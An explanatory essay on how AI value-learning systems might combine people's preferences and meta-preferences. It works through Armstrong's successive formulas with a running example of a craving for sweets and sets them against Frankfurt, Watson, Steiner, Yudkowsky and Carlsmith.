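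Suppose a person's preference "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 50, their preference "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 30, and each preference fully endorses its own reward. The combined reward is 50*R*<sub>b</sub> + 30*R*<sub>s</sub>, where *R*<sub>b</sub> is the bacon reward and *R*<sub>s</sub> is the slimness reward. Eating bacon constantly scores 50, and never eating it scores 30. If eating bacon only at weekends gave half of the bacon reward and nine-tenths of the slimness reward, it would score 25 + 27 = 52, and the system would help the person do that.

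Now add the statement "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 40 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The formula gives slimness a weight of 30 − 40 = −10, so the system would earn reward by making the man fat. He did not ask for that. He only said that he did not care. Armstrong prevents this error by not letting the sum for any reward fall below zero:

Combined reward = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> max(0, Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *w*(*v*) *θ*(*v*, *R*)) *R*

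The slimness reward now drops out, so the system ignores the man's weight. If he wanted to be fat, the system would instead record a positive endorsement of the opposite reward, −*R*<sub>s</sub>. The table shows the effect of each statement when the desire to be slim starts at 30.

| What he adds | How the system records it | Slimness if the new statement has weight 20 | Slimness if it has weight 40 |
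|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be fat" | Endorses −*R*<sub>s</sub> | 10 | −10 |
| "I don't want to care about my weight" | Disowns both *R*<sub>s</sub> and −*R*<sub>s</sub> | 10 | 0 |

At a weight of 20, the two statements have the same effect, so a designer who tested only mild cases would not notice that the system had confused them. Their effects differ once the new statement is stronger than the original desire. Not wanting to care would also weaken a desire to be fat, if he had one.

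The woman who disowns her craving is like the man who doesn't want to care. She would like the system to stop catering to the craving, but she would be surprised if it began hiding the sugar or putting something bitter in the biscuits. If she also wants to avoid sweets to protect her teeth, that is a separate desire with its own weight.

A weight of zero can mean that a person has never thought about something, or that she has thought about it carefully and rejected it. Armstrong therefore replaces the present weight with an estimate of what it would be once she had formed an opinion, though predicting this raises other difficulties.

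### Averaging over every order

A statement can also endorse or disown another statement, which makes it a meta-preference. One of Armstrong's examples is "Short-term values are less important", which disowns "I like eating bacon". Meta-preferences cause a problem when one disowns a desire and another disowns that meta-preference, because the result depends on which the system applies first.

Armstrong's solution is to try every order and take the average. For a given order *σ*, the system goes through the statements one at a time. The first keeps its original weight *W*. Each later statement starts from its own weight and gains or loses according to the statements already processed:

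*W*<sup>*σ*</sup>(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σ *θ*(*u*, *v*) *W*<sup>*σ*</sup>(*u*)), adding over every *u* that comes before *v*

The final weight of *v* is the average of *W*<sup>*σ*</sup>(*v*) over all possible orders. These averages replace the original weights in the earlier formula. Armstrong warns that the mathematics contains "no real insight". The method is useful because it always produces an answer, even when statements refer to one another in a circle.

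Suppose the woman's wish not to crave sweets has an endorsement of −0.8 for the craving. If the system processes the craving first, the craving stays at 60. If it processes the wish first, the craving falls to 60 − 0.8 × 40 = 28, so the average over the two orders is 44. Her gladness about music has an endorsement of +0.8, so music gets 60 in one order and 92 in the other, which average 76.

A meta-preference comes before any given desire in exactly half of the orders, so averaging halves its effect as long as no weight hits zero. Averaging also guarantees that a desire keeps some of its weight. If the woman's loathing of her craving had a weight of 100 and an endorsement of −1, the craving would still keep its full 60 whenever it came first, so it would end at 30. An unwilling addict whose craving had a weight of 100 could not get it below 50, however strongly he disowned it, unless he had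 several separate meta-preferences against it. This fits badly with Armstrong's own standard of adequacy, under which a strong meta-value should strongly influence the result, and even worse with what the addict wants.

The result also depends on which of two ways a programmer encodes the woman's sentence, and her words don't favour either. "I wish I did not crave sweets" can be treated as a comment on another statement, "I like sweets", in which case averaging leaves sweets at 44. Or it can be treated as a comment on the reward for sweets, just as "I'm not worried about my weight" is a comment on the reward for slimness. The order then makes no difference, and the full 32 is subtracted, which leaves sweets at 28.

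She might also have opinions about the rule for combining her values. Armstrong lets a person endorse or disown whole methods of combining values. He then adds up the reward functions that the different methods produce, giving more weight to the methods she endorses. If the woman thought that her considered judgements should always prevail over her appetites, strict precedence would get more weight. Armstrong doubts that many people have strong intuitions about these methods, and he suspects that anyone who does is mostly trying to benefit a particular desire.

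### Starting from comparisons in the head

Armstrong's 2019 version first defines the preferences that the system should weigh. He and Mindermann had shown that behaviour could not reveal them, so he looked to people's mental models of the world. He defines a partial preference as a preference within such a model that compares two situations along one dimension and holds everything else fixed. Examples are "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged.

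Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a normative assumption. The theorem about behaviour does not apply to it because two people who behave identically may make different comparisons in their heads, though someone would have to be able to read those comparisons. Armstrong uses short hypothetical questions to find out what comparisons people would make if asked.

Holding everything else fixed can be hard. *Toy model piece #4* (2019) gives the example of the number of people in an idyllic village, on Earth, and in a civilisation spread across the stars. A person can imagine a village with a few more inhabitants, but not one with a trillion. The population therefore can't vary across this whole range while the type of world stays the same, so a preference about numbers applies separately within each type.

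After collecting the partial preferences, the system groups similar ones and extends each group to cases the person never considered. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The system then scales the groups to make them comparable, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises by itself, since few desires are completely opposed. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

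Grouping matters because people repeat their complaints about desires they disown. If the woman says "I wish I did not crave sweets" on Monday and "I'd love to be rid of my sweet tooth" on Tuesday, a system that grouped these as one meta-preference of weight 40 would subtract 32 once and cut the craving from 60 to 28. A system that counted them separately would subtract 32 twice and cut the craving to zero.

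Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. The system combines the highest meta-preferences first, in the usual way, and works downwards. This requires each meta-preference to refer only to preferences below it, and Armstrong treats loops separately. A higher preference does not always override a lower one. Armstrong writes that a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

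Armstrong gives no formula in this version for how much a meta-preference should change a weight. If it multiplies the weight, as in his 2018 method, one pass from top to bottom leaves the woman's craving at 28 and her love of music at 92. A wish of weight 1 would lower the craving's weight by less than one point, whereas under strict precedence it would eliminate the craving.

Suppose her health gives her a reason of weight 30 not to have sweets in the house. The shopping service will order sweets if her craving has a weight of 44, which outweighs that reason, but not if it has a weight of 28.

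### A principle that covers both tastes

The woman then reads a book about human evolution and adopts the principle that tastes she has only because of how humans evolved should not count. She gives this principle a weight of 20, and its endorsement of both sweets and music is −1. She still wishes she did not crave sweets and is still glad that she loves music. The table gives the final weights under each rule, again with illustrative numbers.

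| Rule | Sweets | Music | Sweets, with the principle | Music, with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher levels always win (2016) | 0 | 60 | 0 | No clear answer |
| One pass from top to bottom (2019) | 28 | 92 | 8 | 72 |
| Average over all orders (2018) | 44 | 76 | 34 | 66 |

Strict precedence cannot resolve the conflict about music, because the principle and her gladness are both second-order preferences. To resolve it, she would need a third-order preference, perhaps that particular verdicts should take priority over general principles.

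The other rules treat the principle as one more consideration. It takes 20 off each taste in the single pass and 10 off each in the average, so the gap between them does not change. If she held it more strongly, at a weight of 50, the single pass would remove the sweets and leave music at 42. The principle would still apply equally to both, and music would survive because she had separately said that she was glad of it. The result would therefore not show that the system had inferred that she meant the principle for sweets and not for music. A taste that she liked just as much but had never mentioned would fall from 60 to 10.

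The woman has now disowned her craving both specifically and through a general principle. Under averaging, the shopping service would still order the sweets, because the craving has a weight of 34 and her health has a weight of 30.

### When popular options win too often

In September 2019 Armstrong found a fault in adding up the scores that represent partial preferences. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* had made these scores symmetrical around zero. If a person ranked three worlds, the worst got −2, the middle one 0 and the best 2, and any world outside the comparison also got 0. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, where he shows the fault, halves these scores, so a comparison between two options gives ½ to the better and −½ to the worse.

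Armstrong's example uses letters, but it could describe the woman's evenings. She prefers a concert to a record, and either to silence. She also prefers a record to television and to the accounts. All five preferences have a weight of 1. The concert wins both of its comparisons and scores 1. The record wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. The system rates them equally, although she prefers the concert to the record. If she then mentions that she would rather hear a record than traffic, the record scores higher than the concert.

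A second oddity is that including the direct comparison between concert and silence increases the gap between them from 1 to 2, even though the comparison adds no information about their order and suggests that the preference is fairly mild.

This fault would favour cravings in particular. A person with a sweet tooth may compare sweets with many things over the day, such as an apple or another hour without a sweet, and each comparison that the sweet won would raise its score. Music might come up only once, so its score would have fewer chances to rise.

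Armstrong's correction is to look for the set of scores that fits the comparisons best. A preference of weight 1 asks for a gap of 1 between the two options. Where the comparisons ask for incompatible gaps, the system picks the scores *U* with the smallest total squared error, counting errors on weightier preferences for more. When each preference compares just two options, it minimises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − [*U*(better<sub>*i*</sub>) − *U*(worse<sub>*i*</sub>)])²

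If the record scores 0, the best fit gives the concert ⅔, silence −⅔, and television and the accounts −1 each. The concert ranks first again, 4/3 above silence, and mentioning the traffic no longer raises the record's rank.

When two preferences directly oppose each other, the best fit is the difference between their weights. The grocery calculation therefore gives the same result, because a craving with weight 28 and an opposing reason with weight 30 give buying sweets a score of −2.

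In this method, a single weight measures both how much better one option is than another and how much it matters to the person that the system gets the comparison right. Armstrong acknowledges that these could differ in other kinds of agent but thinks they are generally the same in humans. Disowned desires look like an exception. When the woman craves a sweet, she finds having one much better than not having one, but she does not want that comparison to matter. Lowering the weight makes the system act as though she found sweets less tempting, so it could wrongly predict what she will do if somebody gives her a box of chocolates.

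Armstrong was still revising the method in October, when *Full toy model for preference learning* applied the whole procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

### Preferences about who one is

Adding preferences together also lets a system neglect some of them completely. Armstrong does not mind this where his preferences are about the world. He wants less poverty and less risk of human extinction, and he would accept working only on extinction if that were the best use of his effort. But he also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, and he would complain if he never read again because generosity gave a slightly better return.

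Armstrong calls wants of the second kind identity preferences, because they concern the kind of person one is. A person can have both kinds of want about the same subject. For example, Armstrong wants humanity to understand black holes, which someone else could achieve, but he also wants to understand them himself.

In March 2019 he proposed combining identity preferences by a smooth minimum, a formula that gives most weight to whichever preference is doing worst. If *G* is the score for generosity and *B* the score for books, and both are equally important, his version is

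[e<sup>−*G*</sup> / (e<sup>−*G*</sup> + e<sup>−*B*</sup>)] *G* + [e<sup>−*B*</sup> / (e<sup>−*G*</sup> + e<sup>−*B*</sup>)] *B*

The fractions add up to 1, and the lower score gets the larger fraction. Suppose a man has ten free hours, and each hour adds 1.1 to generosity or 1 to books. If he spends them all on generosity, the scores are 11 and 0. If he divides the hours equally, the scores are 5.5 and 5. The first plan has the higher sum, 11 to 10.5. But the smooth minimum is almost 0 for the first plan and about 5.2 for the second, so it favors dividing the hours.

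Armstrong offers this only as "something like" what he wants, and under the exact formula the total can fall when one score rises. If the man does no reading, a generosity score of 1 gives a total of about 0.27, while a score of 11 gives about 0.0002. The system would therefore favor his being less generous, because the two scores would be closer. Smooth versions of the minimum that never fall when one score rises would avoid this.

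The woman's love of music may be partly an identity preference. If she only wants to hear music, a system might reasonably replace the music with something she enjoys a little more per hour. If she wants to be someone who loves music, replacing it would take away part of what she cares about, and the smooth minimum would count against it.

Armstrong is willing to let an ordinary preference's weight fall to zero when a person disowns it through her meta-preferences. He is less sure about identity preferences, and suggests that disowning one should perhaps only weaken it, because the person has recognised it as a key part of who she is even though she doesn't approve of it. In a smooth minimum, the system can weaken a preference by raising its starting level. The preference is then less often the lowest-scoring one, so the system gives it less weight.

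A barrister might want to be generous and also want to win every argument, but disown the second desire. The formula gives more weight to the desire with the lower score, so if generosity scores 4 and winning scores 1, winning gets 95% of the weight. Raising the starting level for winning by 5 brings its score to 6 and cuts its share to 12%, so the system prioritizes generosity. But if he began to lose every argument and the score for winning fell from 6 to 2, its share would rise to 88%. A barrister who could no longer win an argument might feel that he had lost himself, even if he disliked the need to win. If the system had deleted the preference, it would have no basis for responding to that loss.

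In his fuller account that June, Armstrong treated the smooth minimum as one option and said that the trade-offs people make in their own minds should ultimately decide how preferences combine. He had already suggested asking whether each preference belongs in the sum or in the smooth minimum. The woman would probably put her craving in the sum, where the system could leave it unsatisfied, but a pastry chef with the same craving and the same wish to be rid of it might not.

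## When higher-order preferences conflict, loop or never end

Each of Armstrong's rules lets a woman's opinion of her craving for sweets change how much the craving counts. The philosopher Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why a second-order desire should have this authority. Her wish not to crave sweets is itself a desire, so including it only adds another desire to the conflict. Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his desires he acts on, and Watson argues that a person can likewise have several second-order desires and not care which of them wins. A third-order desire would not help, because she might not care about that either.

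Frankfurt saw this danger in 1971 and wrote that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson replies that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. And if the commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action. The woman can resolve to have fruit after dinner without forming any view of her desires.

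A higher-order desire can also have a bad origin. *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, raises the possibility that someone has implanted one by microchip or hypnotism. If a company selling diet drinks had hypnotised the woman into despising her sweet tooth, a system that always followed her higher-order desires would serve the company's interests.

### Decisions and judgements

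Frankfurt replied to Watson in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). As Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), Frankfurt conceded that his remark about commitment had been obscure but denied that stopping has to be arbitrary. He compared it to adding up a column of figures. Someone could keep checking her sum forever, but she has a good reason to stop once her answers agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Similarly, a person can stop examining her desires when no conflict or doubt remains. She then decides, and her decision makes one desire fully her own. The desire she rejects may persist, but it becomes an "outlaw" with no claim to satisfaction.

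The comparison with arithmetic fits less well when a person is torn between two desires. Holton points out in *Identification* (2009) that such a person, unlike someone whose sums agree, takes a side while the conflict continues. Holton adds that Frankfurt never analyses what this decision consists of, and certainly not in terms of desires.

A system that followed Frankfurt's reply would look for decisions. It would be good evidence if the woman cancelled her monthly box of chocolates and never reopened the question, but poor evidence if she made a resolution and reconsidered it every evening. But people also announce decisions that flatter them. Peeters describes a student who is jealous of a rival's grade and sides with his desire to congratulate him, perhaps because he wants to seem a good loser to others and to himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to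 Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later changed his account again, relying on a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. A system that followed this account would look for the absence of any effort to change, which is hard to distinguish from resignation.

Watson thinks authority comes from a person's values. These are the principles and ends that the person, when calm and not deceiving themselves, would describe as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People mostly apply their values to courses of action, and only afterwards, if at all, to their desires. A system that followed Watson would therefore give at least as much weight to "fruit is a better way to end a meal" as to "I wish I did not crave sweets".

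Usually the two go together, since the woman's reasons for eating fruit are also reasons to want her craving to lose. They can separate when a wish comes from upbringing, as in Watson's example of a man raised to think that divorce is always wrong. He no longer sees any justification for staying married, but his aversion to divorce persists. Watson gives this aversion no more authority than hunger. A system that read the man's messages might give it too much authority, because he may still feel guilty and call divorce wicked.

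The timing of a question also matters. Watson observes that a strong desire can temporarily make a person think its object is worthwhile. If the woman defends sweets when the box is open but not an hour before or after, the system should give more weight to the calmer answers. But it should not discount everything she says about appetites, since even when she is not hungry, she may think that eating is worthwhile when one is hungry.

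Watson also suggests a way to tell whether a desire should count for less or for nothing. One man chooses celibacy because he thinks it will be the most fulfilling life for him, but he still regards giving up sex as a loss. Another thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss at all. A system should keep some positive weight on the first man's desire and none on the second's. It could ask the woman whether she would regard giving up a slice of wedding cake as a loss.

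A different question is whether losing the appetite itself would be a loss. Watson imagines a person who never feels hungry and gets all her nourishment from tasteless capsules. Many people would find this disturbing, which suggests they value having an appetite as well as satisfying it. Someone might say she would miss her love of music but not her craving for sweets.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, separates what seems to a person to be a reason from what she judges to be one. The taste of a chocolate dessert might seem to her to be a reason to have one tonight, and on reflection she might agree. When she is annoyed with a colleague, the fact that an incident makes him look bad might seem to her to be a reason to bring it up at a meeting, but on reflection she might disagree. Something can still seem to her to be a reason after she has rejected it. If people's verdicts are like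 this, a system should be ready to record that she approves of having dessert tonight without concluding that she approves of her sweet tooth.

Watson admits that it is hard to say what valuing something is, or to distinguish it from wanting by watching behaviour, and that the idea that most people have a coherent plan of life is partly a fiction. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, he later conceded that someone may freely do a thing because it is fun, without judging it best.

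His objection weakens strict precedence the most. It is less of a problem for Armstrong's later rules, but the designer still has to decide whether a meta-preference's weight should measure how strongly the woman feels or how firmly she would defend the judgement when calm.

### The second-largest slice

A higher-order preference should sometimes be overridden, even when a person holds it sincerely. Armstrong's polite guest accepts the rule that an option she won't take should not affect her choice, but she breaks it by politely avoiding the largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 120, 100 and 80 grams, she takes the 100-gram slice. If the 120-gram slice is removed, she takes the 80-gram slice instead.

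A system that has only two levels of preference and always follows the higher one would treat her manners as a mistake and might "correct" it by giving her a larger slice.

On Watson's account, the guest can avoid this without the third-order preference that Armstrong gave her. She judges that taking the largest slice would be greedy, and she realises that her rule, which she adopted with other cases in mind, does not suit this one. This seems closer to how people decide at a dinner table, where few consult third-order preferences.

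Another way to save the rule is to describe the options differently. If "the largest slice left" is a different option from "a 100-gram slice", the guest never reverses her choice between the same two things. But Morgenbesser could defend switching pies the same way, by saying that blueberry pie when cherry is available is a different dessert from blueberry pie when it isn't. A system can accept the guest's description and reject his only if it knows that people care about greed but not about whether cherry pie is available.

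In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong hoped for an AI system that could do this philosophical work by itself. It would discover the rule, come up with the slice of cake as a counterexample, and correctly infer that people would keep their manners and accept a more complicated rule.

### Preferences that go round in circles

Holton describes how the decisions in Frankfurt's account could form a circle, with a person deciding in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a student sides with music over study, study over sleep, and sleep over music, and permanently disowns each losing desire. If she compares music and study first, she disowns study, then sleep beats music, and only sleep remains. If she starts with study and sleep, only music remains, and if she starts with sleep and music, only study remains. She would decide each pair the same way every time, so the order of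 comparison alone determines which desires she disowns.

A different kind of circle arises when meta-preferences refer to one another. Second-order desires can also conflict, as in Levine's example, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, of a person who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person", because he can no longer side with any of his ordinary desires, though many people live with milder conflicts.

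The woman might want to be more disciplined and care less about spontaneity, but also want to be more spontaneous and care less about discipline. In this example, each wish has a weight of 40 and fully disowns the other, with an endorsement of −1. Her wish for discipline also disowns her craving for sweets, with an endorsement of −0.8, and the craving starts at 60.

A fixed order of levels gives no answer here, because neither wish is above the other. Averaging over every order in which the system could process the three, as Armstrong did in 2018, leaves the craving at about 49. One reader of Armstrong's method suggested instead that the system should adjust all the weights repeatedly until they settle. If *W* is a preference's original weight, *θ* an endorsement and *w*<sub>*n*</sub> the weight after *n* rounds, and no weight can fall below zero, the rule is

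*w*<sub>*n*+1</sub>(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *θ*(*u*, *v*) *w*<sub>*n*</sub>(*u*))

For the woman, the weights never settle:

| Round | Wish for discipline | Wish for spontaneity | Craving for sweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In the first round, the two wishes cancel each other, while the wish for discipline, at its original strength, cuts the craving to 28. In the second round, nothing opposes the wishes or the craving, so both wishes return to 40 and the craving returns to 60. Her health reason stays at 30, so the shopping service will order sweets if it stops after an even number of rounds and leave them off the list if it stops after an odd number.

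A weight of 20 for each wish would be stable, because another round would leave both weights unchanged, with the craving at 44. The programmer could reach this result by moving each weight only halfway towards its new value in each round. But any other pair of weights that adds up to 40, such as 40 and 0, is also stable, and the craving could end anywhere from 28 to 60 depending on the pair. If the system adjusted the two wishes one at a time, whichever it adjusted first would drop to zero and stay there.

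With weaker criticism, the weights would settle without help. If each wish had an endorsement of −0.9 for the other, repetition would bring both to about 21 and the craving to about 43. The weights keep alternating only when the criticism is as strong as the wish it is directed at. If they do, the woman probably has a real conflict, and a designer would do better to ask her about it than to pick the answer from round 50.

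### Levels that never end

Even when her preferences don't form a loop, a person can have an opinion about each of her opinions. The woman wishes she didn't crave sweets. She also wishes she were less hard on herself about the craving, and she sometimes suspects that going easy on herself is an excuse.

Armstrong's 2016 proposal allowed at most three levels of meta-preference, partly because he thought an unlimited number might not converge. But the result can depend on how many levels a system allows. Suppose that at each level the woman fully disowns the preference below it, with a weight of 40. With one level of meta-preference, her craving falls from 60 to 20. With two, the second cancels the first and the craving returns to 60. With three it is 20 again, and with four it is 60.

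Steiner compares a person who acts on meta-preferences to water flowing downhill. When people change their desires, for instance by developing more empathy, they probably also change their views about what to change next. The water might stop in a nearby lake, which represents someone still recognisably human whose preferences are somewhat different and perhaps more consistent. Or it might run out to the ocean, which represents a dull state that many different people would end up in, with little left of what any of them was like.

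Whether her preferences settle can depend on how much each change makes her want another. Suppose the woman's discipline is 40 on a scale of 100 and she would like it to be 46. At 46 she would like 49, and each further increase she wants is half the size of the last, so she levels off at 52. If she instead always wanted a fifth more discipline than she had, she would go from 40 to 48, 58, 69 and 83, and eventually reach the top of the scale, as would everyone else who felt that way.

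Steiner distinguishes two ways for a value learner to handle the endless levels. In the first, which he calls the generator approach, each level produces the level below it. A learner needs some model of the woman to work out what she wants, and the obvious one to use is the one she thinks best. So it uses its current model of her to predict which model that is. If the result is a different model, it switches to that one and repeats the step, until the result is the model it is already using. The regress then ends because repeating the step would give the same result. The approach makes sense because a single mind produces a person's opinions at every level.

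To work, the search needs a model that can evaluate whole models of the person, and it must end with a model that resembles real people and judges easy cases as they do. Steiner worries that humans can't do this evaluation, because they are inconsistent and cannot hold a complete model of themselves in their heads. A model of the woman that could approve or reject detailed models of her would already differ from her, and could differ in other ways that nobody had noticed. The search might also find several models that choose themselves, just as the woman's two wishes had many stable weights, or it might find only one that is very unlike her.

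Sudden changes make distance harder to judge. Reading one textbook might change what a person wants to become in a way unrelated to its subject. A listener at Steiner's talk suggested that a remote state might not be so bad if a person could reach it in a single jump. Steiner mostly agreed that jumps need not undermine his account, but he doubted that one jump makes the distance small. He hoped that a richer representation of people might supply intermediate stages, much as software can turn one face into another through images that all look like faces.

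Steiner prefers the second, patch approach, in which the learner begins with a model of ordinary preferences and treats higher levels as corrections that quickly become unimportant. The levels can be different parts of a mixed model, so the learner never has to find a single judge for all of them. If the woman's meta-preferences had endorsements of −0.3 instead of −1, including one level would put her craving at 48, two at 51.6, three at 50.5 and four at 50.8, so it would hardly matter where the learner stopped.

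Steiner drew some hope from conversation that a few levels might be enough. When a driver flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers, he relies on her working out why he did it, and she relies on his having expected that. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, but the drivers understand each other after a few steps, and the later steps need less detail than the earlier ones. Steiner concedes that preferences may be different, because a person judging her preferences has to consider all of them, and judging that judgement gives her more to consider, so each level may be more complicated than the one below.

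In one version of the approach, a designer asks a trained AI model what people want, and then what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. The second request moves the answer in a direction the model has learned to associate with self-improvement, without making the model simulate anyone's growth. People do much the same when asked what a better person would do, since they already have ideas about better people and don't need to imagine years of reflection.

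This is practical, but the model's idea of self-improvement may differ from the user's, and may not even correspond to a human concept. If it does, it will probably reflect what people commonly say about self-improvement, much of which recommends discipline. The retired accountant who is delighted to have acted on impulse might then get a correction that favours the vegetarian café. The approach also doesn't suit someone who wants to remake her life, because it depends on corrections being small.

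### How many levels people have

The regress may be less of a problem in practice than it looks. In one online discussion of value learning, a participant doubted that most people have more than two levels of higher-order preferences. Another objected that a person can keep asking why she wants something through dozens of layers. The first agreed, but had meant only preferences that people can put into words and that explain the ones below them. When people discover a tension in their values, such as between fear of global warming and faith in free markets, they often seem to settle it much more by how they feel and what their friends think than by any principle about which value should win.

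This is casual observation, but it fits the example of the dinner guest. If it is right, a learner could model only the few levels of preference a person has. Steiner cautions that a learner that copied exactly what people compute would imitate them, including their mistakes, which is not the purpose of value learning.

If the woman had preferences at only two levels, she would also have none that could settle the conflict between discipline and spontaneity. She might form one if asked, and it could depend on who asked and how they phrased the question.

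## Predicting verdicts a person has not yet formed

The woman knows what she thinks of her craving for sweets and her love of music, but she has no opinion about most of her tastes. She enjoys gossip, for example, but has never asked herself whether she is glad she does. Armstrong's 2018 rule gives each statement the weight it would have once she had formed an opinion. The rule assumes she would form the same opinion however she came to consider the question.

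Armstrong's example of liposuction suggests that a person's verdict on something new can depend on how it is first described. Suppose a man who likes bacon and wants to keep slim has never heard of the operation. He will probably disapprove of it if the first sentence he hears about it begins "lazy people can cheat by", and approve if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". He already dislikes cheating and admires efficiency, and the opening words determine which of these attitudes he applies. He may then keep his verdict for years and defend it sincerely.

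The woman's verdict on gossip could also depend on whether a friend remarks that some people pass the time picking over their neighbours' troubles or that people stay close by keeping up with one another's news. So a system that predicts her verdict has to decide which circumstances to predict for. Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave very different answers.

### Short questions

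Armstrong wants the system to predict how a person, as she is now, would answer a short question. He explains in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. While writing, he was not thinking about his taste in music, but he could have described it at once if asked.

A hypothetical, in this sense, is any brief event that would make a person compare two situations in her head, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. She doesn't have to answer aloud. Armstrong imagines a map that links every such event in a short period, perhaps a week, to the comparison it would prompt if it came first, since earlier hypotheticals might affect her response. Nobody could present her with all of them, so the system would have to estimate most of the map.

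The questions can be about subjects that are new to her. Armstrong asks, for example, whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them. He calls such questions one-step hypotheticals, because she takes one step beyond her everyday judgements without becoming cleverer or better educated. He later proposed giving her answers less weight when they concern extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world of conscious plants, even if she feels sure of her answers, because her ordinary concepts may not work there.

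Asking a person a question that takes a minute to answer gives the system little opportunity to change her, and researchers can check some of the system's predictions by asking her. They could not check a prediction of what she would think after a century of study.

But both sentences about liposuction are short, so the method allows both, and they give opposite answers. Armstrong expects such contradictions and thinks their pattern is informative. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a hypothetical person who is asked many times what he would pay for a small violin. His answers average about 5.5 but vary widely. They differ by time of day and by whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The system could take the average, or give extra weight to the evening prices because there are fewer of them. It could also try to find out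 whether he values handmade things or just briefly warms to the word. Armstrong would consult the person's meta-preferences to decide among these options.

Averaging gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions. Suppose the woman would disown gossip with a strength of 40 when given the unflattering description, and endorse it with a strength of 40 when given the flattering one. One question of each kind gives an average of zero, but three unflattering questions and one flattering one give −20. It would be better to infer from the two answers that she dislikes enjoying other people's misfortunes and likes feeling close to her friends. The system could then look at what she gossips about. If it is mostly engagements and new jobs, the flattering description is more accurate.

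Armstrong thinks that in practice the system could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled any further data. It would have to infer the rest from the person's habits with other objects, such as naming higher prices in the evening. A reader questioned whether the later answers are the spoiled ones, since people usually expect an opinion to become more valid the longer they think about it.

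### What she would want if she knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal for using opinions people would reach after much longer thought. It starts with the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

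Yudkowsky extends this from facts to character. He asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. He adds that the AI should extrapolate their wishes in the way they want them extrapolated. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, concerns humanity as a whole, and it is "coherent" in that the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Applied to the woman alone, it would predict her verdict on gossip if she knew how the stories affected the people in them and had become kinder, assuming she wishes to be kinder.

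So the proposal uses meta-preferences to determine both what sort of person she would become and which ways of changing her mind count. If she is willing to learn from books and friends but not from a hypnotist, the extrapolation should leave the hypnotist out.

A man brought up to think that his attraction to men is wicked would probably disown it if asked a short question about it. Five years later, with friends who live openly, he might be glad of it. A system that used only his present answers would spend those five years helping him suppress a desire he might come to value. Knowing more facts might not be enough to change his mind, because he might also need the company and the time.

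Armstrong distrusts long reflection because its conditions are so unlike ordinary life. He points out that people will endorse almost anything in some circumstances, and that the values of someone who thinks for a very long time may simply drift. His system would count "I want the preferences I would have after long reflection" as one meta-preference among others, with whatever weight the person gave it. It would not directly use the preferences reflection produced.

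A participant in an online discussion objected that some people want to work out their values by doing philosophy. A system that took this wish seriously would seemingly have to learn to do philosophy itself. Armstrong replied that such a person would probably see the point of what Armstrong's system produced, but would find parts of it ad hoc. That may be good enough for the woman, who has no philosophical ambitions, but a philosopher could lose what he cares about most.

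Franklin and colleagues argue that even idealised preferences depend on meta-preferences. Many fields define a person's true interests as what she would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think, but she may or may not want those conditions to decide what counts as her true preference. The retired accountant, who is pleased that he acted on impulse, might deny that an afternoon's reflection would improve his verdict on the doughnut.

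The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether idealised verdicts have any special authority, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they may lead to different values. Suppose the woman would see gossip as a harmless comfort after a year of visiting lonely patients, but would be ashamed of it after a year of studying ethics. She could know all the relevant facts in both cases. She could ask an idealised version of herself which year to trust, but she would first have to choose which version to ask.

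Carlsmith concludes that such processes can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for without strong assumptions about how they would turn out. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as the man with the boxes does. They can also decide how far to trust various processes and imagined selves. But Carlsmith thinks a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become, because at some point she has to create that self. If he is right, a system that finds that the woman's verdict depends on how she spends the year should tell her so and let her choose how to spend it.

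The same argument applies to short questions, since relying on the present self is also a choice. Armstrong accepts this and describes his method as constructing a person's preferences rather than discovering them. Long reflection is riskier, though, because it could change every value she would use to judge the result, whereas rephrasing a short question might reverse only her view of gossip.

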